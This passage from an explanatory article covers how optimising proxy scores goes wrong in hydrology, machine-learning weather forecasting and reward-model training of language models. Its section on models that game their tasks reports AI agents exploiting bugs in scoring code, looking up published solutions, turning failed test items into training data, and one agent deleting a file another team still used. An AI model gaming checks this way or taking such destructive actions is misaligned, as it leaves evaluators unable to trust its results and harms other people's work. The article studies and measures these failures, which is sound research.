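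Cinkus and colleagues tried 130,321 combinations of errors in the two floods with nine scores. Only NSE and an index based on absolute errors were always best when the second flood was predicted perfectly, whatever the error in the first. The Liu mean efficiency, a variant of KGE for extreme flows, rewards r × a = 1, which would make predictions of the flood of 60 correct on average. But it gave perfect scores to many models that were wrong about both floods. The example has only two events and no timing errors, so it exaggerates how often cancellation would decide a ranking, but it shows that fixing one defect in a score can create another way to score well.

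NSE and KGE also share some weaknesses. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2025), in *High Nash Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance*, point out that models of strongly seasonal rivers generally score well on both. If the yearly cycle accounts for 80 percent of a river's variance, a model that repeats the average year has an NSE of 0.8, even though it predicts the same flows in a drought as in a wet year. Both scores are also statistically uncertain, which *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling* attributes to a few days with very large errors that can largely determine a river's score.

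Hydrologists disagree about whether to replace NSE and KGE. Williams (2025) argued for using RMSE and mean absolute error instead. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, reply that comparisons between rivers would still mix a model's accuracy with how variable each river is. They also value NSE and KGE as standard tests that let researchers compare models. Switching to RMSE wouldn't help with floods either, since for a given correlation RMSE is also lowest when a equals r.

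Median NSE is still the main measure in recent comparisons. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) tests a model built on physical processes against LSTMs. On 64 held-out British basins, the process-based model had a median NSE of 0.755, compared with 0.723 for the better LSTM. On American basins, it scored 0.674, compared with 0.722.

When basin characteristics don't reveal how a river behaves, the process-based model still has to simulate one specific river, but an LSTM can output the mean of several possibilities. Squared error rewards this hedging, which could account for some of the LSTMs' lead on the American basins.

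### The double penalty in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have long known a version of this problem as the double penalty. Suppose a storm raises the wind by 10 metres per second in one town, but the forecast puts it in the next town. The squared error is 100 in the town the storm hit and another 100 in the town where it was forecast, whereas a forecast of no storm would have had a total squared error of only 100.

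If each town is equally likely to be hit, these are the expected totals over both:

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Full storm in one town | 100 |
| No storm | 100 |
| Half-strength storm in both towns | 50 |

The half-strength storm scores much better, although it is the one outcome that can't happen. When meteorologists use squared error only to evaluate physics-based models, the double penalty makes comparisons harder but doesn't change the forecasts. Those models still produce complete storms because they simulate the motion of the atmosphere, whereas a neural network trained on squared error learns to blur them.

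*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the blur the same way Gupta and colleagues derived the damped floods. For a given correlation with the truth, squared error is lowest when the ratio of the forecast's variability to the real variability equals that correlation. The paper applies this result separately to weather patterns of different sizes. Patterns thousands of kilometres across stay predictable for days, so a network keeps them near full strength. Smaller patterns become unpredictable sooner, so the network weakens them.

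A low-resolution version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather network, learned to smooth its forecasts in this way. For temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 kilometres, the strength of the forecast pattern closely tracked its correlation with the true pattern through most of training. When training extended to forecasts three days ahead, the smoothing increased the further ahead the model forecast.

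### Retraining GraphCast with a modified loss

Subich and colleagues repaired the loss by splitting squared error into two parts. For patterns of one size, let the true strength be 1, the forecast strength a, and the correlation c. The squared error is

(a − 1)² + 2a × (1 − c)

The first part penalises the wrong strength and the second penalises putting features in the wrong place. Because a multiplies the second part, a network that can't place a storm correctly can reduce the penalty by weakening it. The modified loss removes that option:

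(a − 1)² + 2 × max(a², 1) × (1 − c)

With c at 0.8, the two formulas favour different strengths:

| Forecast strength a | Squared error | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The full loss sums these terms over all pattern sizes and adds no new settings to tune. Like KGE, it depends on variability and correlation, but it works in mini-batches because each GraphCast training example contains enough values to compute both. One example is a forecast for the whole globe, with about 86 million values at each six-hour step.

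The researchers fine-tuned the published GraphCast for about 26 GPU-days. Training similar models from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They tested the fine-tuned model on the weather of 2022.

In the original model's five-day forecasts, patterns with wavelengths of about 1,250 kilometres had lost a quarter of their energy, and smaller ones had lost more. Subich and colleagues put the retrained model's effective resolution at 160 kilometres, but that figure measures a different fault. The retrained model didn't lose detail in the same way, and its long forecasts instead contained too much variation in patterns smaller than 160 kilometres.

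The change improved predictions of storm strength. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 kilometres of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. For tropical cyclones over the summer of 2022, retraining removed the original model's growing tendency to understate their strength without making their predicted positions less accurate. Forecasts of strong surface winds also became more realistic. Forecasts of temperature extremes hardly changed, because the original already predicted them well.

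Restoring full strength should raise the squared error for each individual forecast. In the table, it rises from 0.36 to 0.40 at the same correlation. A developer who ranked the models by RMSE might therefore reject the sharper one, even though the higher error doesn't mean its forecast contains less information.

Subich and colleagues also had to rule out the possibility that the network was just adding meaningless detail. They treated nine forecasts started 12 hours apart as an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. The RMSE of the ensemble average changed little, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for the whole range, improved for most variables.

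Not all of that improvement came from the new loss. The researchers also gave GraphCast the same extra training with mean absolute error as the loss. That version scored better on CRPS than the one trained with the new loss in eight of 12 comparisons, covering four variables at three horizons, even though its forecasts were still too smooth. Choosing between the two by CRPS would therefore often have favoured the blurrier model.

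Rain was another weak spot, with a worse CRPS at short horizons. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is patchy and never negative, so it doesn't split naturally into the waves that the loss uses. They caution that realistic detail doesn't guarantee physically plausible forecasts, and warn against "confusing what's easy to calculate with what's truly important".

### Training on a probabilistic score

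Another remedy is to stop asking the network for a single forecast. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained a network at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to produce an ensemble, with a version of CRPS as the loss. For each place and variable, the score is

(average distance of the forecasts from the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between the forecasts)

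Suppose the wind will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal probability. If every forecast in the ensemble is 20, the score is 10 − 0 = 10. If each forecast is independently 10 or 30 with equal probability, the average distance from the outcome is still 10, but the average distance between two forecasts is also 10. The score subtracts half of that distance, so the expected score is 10 − 5 = 5. Lower is better, so the blurred forecast of 20 no longer has the best score.

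The network receives random noise along with the current weather, and different noise gives a different forecast. To limit computation, Lang and colleagues generated only two or four forecasts per training example. CRPS is biased for such small ensembles, but with two forecasts, the standard correction lets one take any value without penalty if the other exactly matches the outcome. They therefore used a blend of 95 percent corrected and 5 percent ordinary CRPS. Once trained, the network can generate as many forecasts as its users have the computing power to run.

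In a comparison covering February to September 2024, the network's 50-member ensembles scored 5 to 20 percent better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables above the surface. The network's forecasts showed no visible blurring even ten days ahead, while an ECMWF network trained on squared error had lost fine detail by then. Its rain forecasts were better than the physics-based ones for about eight days and worse after that, probably because its ensemble's range was too narrow.

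The network was also worse in the stratosphere, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the loss function. It weighted errors by air pressure, so in the higher-resolution version an error at 50 hectopascals, about 20 kilometres up, counted one twentieth as much as one at 1,000 hectopascals, near the ground. The weights had a practical purpose, but they reduced the stratosphere's influence on training even though the evaluation still covered it.

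Google's models avoid blur in more than one way. Lang and colleagues name NeuralGCM, which combines a physics solver with a neural network, among earlier models trained on similar probabilistic scores. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses squared error as its loss but still produces sharp ensembles, because the network learns to remove noise from a corrupted weather map, and starting from different noise gives different complete forecasts. Squared error therefore blurs the weather only when the network has to produce a single forecast.

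CRPS also fails to penalise some errors, because it scores each place separately. In the two-town example, a correct ensemble would have the storm hit exactly one town in every forecast. Another ensemble could place storms in the two towns independently, so that a quarter of its forecasts had both towns hit and another quarter had neither. Each town would still have a 50 percent chance of a storm, and the expected CRPS would be the same. The second ensemble would mislead an emergency planner deciding whether one rescue team could cover both towns.

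Lang and colleagues' forecast maps look realistic, but the first version of their model produced spurious ripples in fields that should have been smooth. They reduced the ripples by changing how the network builds each forecast from the previous one, while keeping CRPS as the loss. Their main comparisons also average over all weather, most of it unremarkable. A network needs realistic variability to predict a severe hurricane, but checking whether it gets the strength right requires a separate test on storms, like the one Subich and colleagues ran.

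## Language models trained on learned reward scores

Chatbot developers have no direct measurements of helpfulness to check a score against, as weather forecasters have for storms. They instead train a second network to imitate human judgements and use its output as the score. To study how this proxy fails, researchers have replaced the humans with another network that can score any answer, and treated its scores as the true ones. They can then measure how the proxy diverges from those scores as optimisation continues.

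### How a reward model works

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. Its training data are comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. If the preferred answer has reward a and the other has reward b, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

This loss is the log score for a stated probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) that people prefer the first answer. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 percent. The loss has a separate term for each comparison, so it suits mini-batch training.

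Developers can use the reward in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a learned reward score can fit people's comparisons well and still be a poor training target. The language model's answers change during training and can end up unlike any that people compared.

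### The gold-versus-proxy experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

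One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 answers, it selected one about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimised model's answers have become. If every answer it now gives is ten times as likely as before, the KL is log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the gold reward:

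Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own fitted values. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
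| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so it is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

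Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the language model could gain more gold reward before the decline. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons brought an improvement, but training on the same ones four times did not. A larger language model hardly changed the KL at which the gold reward peaked.

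Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, a common precaution. At any given KL, models trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward. The penalty only kept the language model from moving as far from its starting point, so it worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. It gave "A sponge" a lower reward than an answer about potholes (0.55) to the same question, which the proxy selected from 30,000 candidates. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want.

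### Four kinds of proxy failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the other examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

| Kind | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect noise | A team picks basketball players by height alone |
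| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship fails | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy doesn't bring about the goal | A teacher raises grades without improving learning |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The forecasters that learned from their records that insulin raises glucose would lead a dosing program into a causal failure.

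Regressional failure alone can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then an answer whose proxy reward is 2 above average has an expected gold reward 1 above average. The expected gold reward still rises with the proxy reward, though only half as fast.

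Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy could learn to reward length without limit. Training would then produce answers far longer than any in the comparisons, so long that extra length no longer helps.

Noise with a different distribution could also make over-optimisation harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large proxy errors are. It also matters which answers the errors affect. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) modelled a proxy that ranked answers correctly except for the very best, whose order it reversed. The results looked acceptable at a small KL but collapsed as the KL grew. Because such a fault affects few answers, a test of the proxy's average accuracy could easily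 miss it.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Developers need to know where the peak is before they pass it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-versus-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived and tested a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

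√(the smaller of log M and KL)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once the KL exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a decline. Log M is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data only doubles the useful KL and raises the achievable gain by about 40 percent.

The rule fitted the peak gold rewards closely, but so did a formula using log M without the square root, which gives more optimistic predictions for larger datasets. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of existing answers, not reinforcement learning.

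*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses real human ratings instead of a gold model. It uses a few hundred items, each rated by several people, to predict how much human-rated quality will improve as optimisation increases. The predictions beat simpler baselines, but the paper tests them only up to a KL of 0.10. Choosing the better of two answers produces a KL of about 0.19, so the method can't yet locate the point in a typical training run where human-rated quality peaks.

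Developers can't avoid the problem by training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

### What training on a proxy teaches, and which remedies help

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) examined what language models learn from particular proxies. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, against proxies built on the same two. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off without falling much, which they attribute to a KL penalty.

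Neither proxy could check facts, but their errors led to opposite behaviours in the trained models. When asked about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97 to 100 percent of the time, up from 83 and 95 percent before training. Models trained against the Llama proxy invented details much less often, but they left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

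Wang and colleagues then tried several remedies on one combination, the Qwen model with the Qwen proxy. Some used occasional gold checks, which replaced an answer's proxy reward with its gold reward, minus a penalty if the proxy reward had been much too high. The table shows how often two independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Remedy | Preferred to the original (%) |
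|---|---|
| None | 66.6 |
| Penalty for long answers | 60.4 |
| Lower reward of two different proxies | 61.4 |
| Gold checks on 2 percent of answers, large fines | 67.2 |
| Gold checks on 20 percent of answers, small fines | 71.4 |
| Gold checks where the main proxy's reward far exceeded another's | 73.1 |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, even though the expected penalty was the same. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to a few answers dominating each training update when penalties were rare and large. Giving rare lows a very large weight in glucose training causes a similar problem. In practice, gold checks would mean careful human review. These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the best checking rate for a large model could be quite different.

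Using several reward models may still help, despite the poor result for two proxies. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that averaging the rewards, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement are all versions of one formula for lowering uncertain rewards. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that combining rewards cautiously substantially reduced over-optimisation in earlier experiments, particularly with noisy labels. But these methods can't correct an error that all the reward models share, such as an inability to check facts.

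Another remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the language model's current answers during training and use them to update the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated updates slow over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Models that game their tasks

Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial failure in their experiment because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones. Current models also learn from rewards that software calculates, for example by testing whether code works. This gives them other ways to score well without doing the task, such as tampering with the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "reward hacking" when training leads models to unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

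METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the evaluation group's scoring code instead of solving its tasks. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and acknowledged that users wouldn't want them.

In more recent measurements, the rate of cheating varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

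*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1 percent of their passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Explicit rules and a warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under such instructions.

How much agents cheat depends on the opportunity to cheat as well as the model. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent cheated on one mathematics benchmark, while an automated check flagged most runs on another benchmark for cheating. Agents built on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 usually cheated by writing training data from the test items they had failed. The GPT agents cheated less, and when they did, they mostly repeated the same method with different random seeds and kept the best score.

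*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling cheating rates from different tests. It cites one comparison within a model family. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with added reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This suggests that training on rewards can encourage cheating, but one pair of models can't show how general the effect is.

### How far the comparison with forecasters holds

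Glucose forecasters can also over-optimise a proxy. De Bois and colleagues' network with an accuracy weight of zero had the best CG-EGA results and by far the worst RMSE. Limiting the optimisation helps in both fields. PICA stops when a network becomes less accurate than persistence, which serves much the same purpose as a KL penalty.

A forecaster, however, doesn't search for ways to exploit its grader, and it can't edit the scoring code or look up the test readings. Training can still lead it to any forecast that the loss rewards, such as 65 mg/dL for every risky history. Its developers could also inflate the score by training a network with many random seeds and reporting only the best test result, which is best-of-n selection with the test score as the proxy.

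Glucose forecasts can also be compared with true values, because the sensor supplies the actual reading 30 minutes after the forecast. An error grid puts the same pair of forecast and actual values in the same zone, however unusual the forecaster is. A reward model's scores, by contrast, can become less reliable as the language model's answers move away from the reward model's training data. Forecast developers can therefore check accuracy throughout training with almost no extra work, while chatbot developers need new human judgements to find out whether quality is still improving.

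A glucose reading doesn't show whether a forecast prevented harm. To plot Gao and colleagues' curves for a clinical loss, researchers would need a measure of harm as the gold reward, such as the time simulated patients spend below 70 mg/dL when they act on the forecasts.
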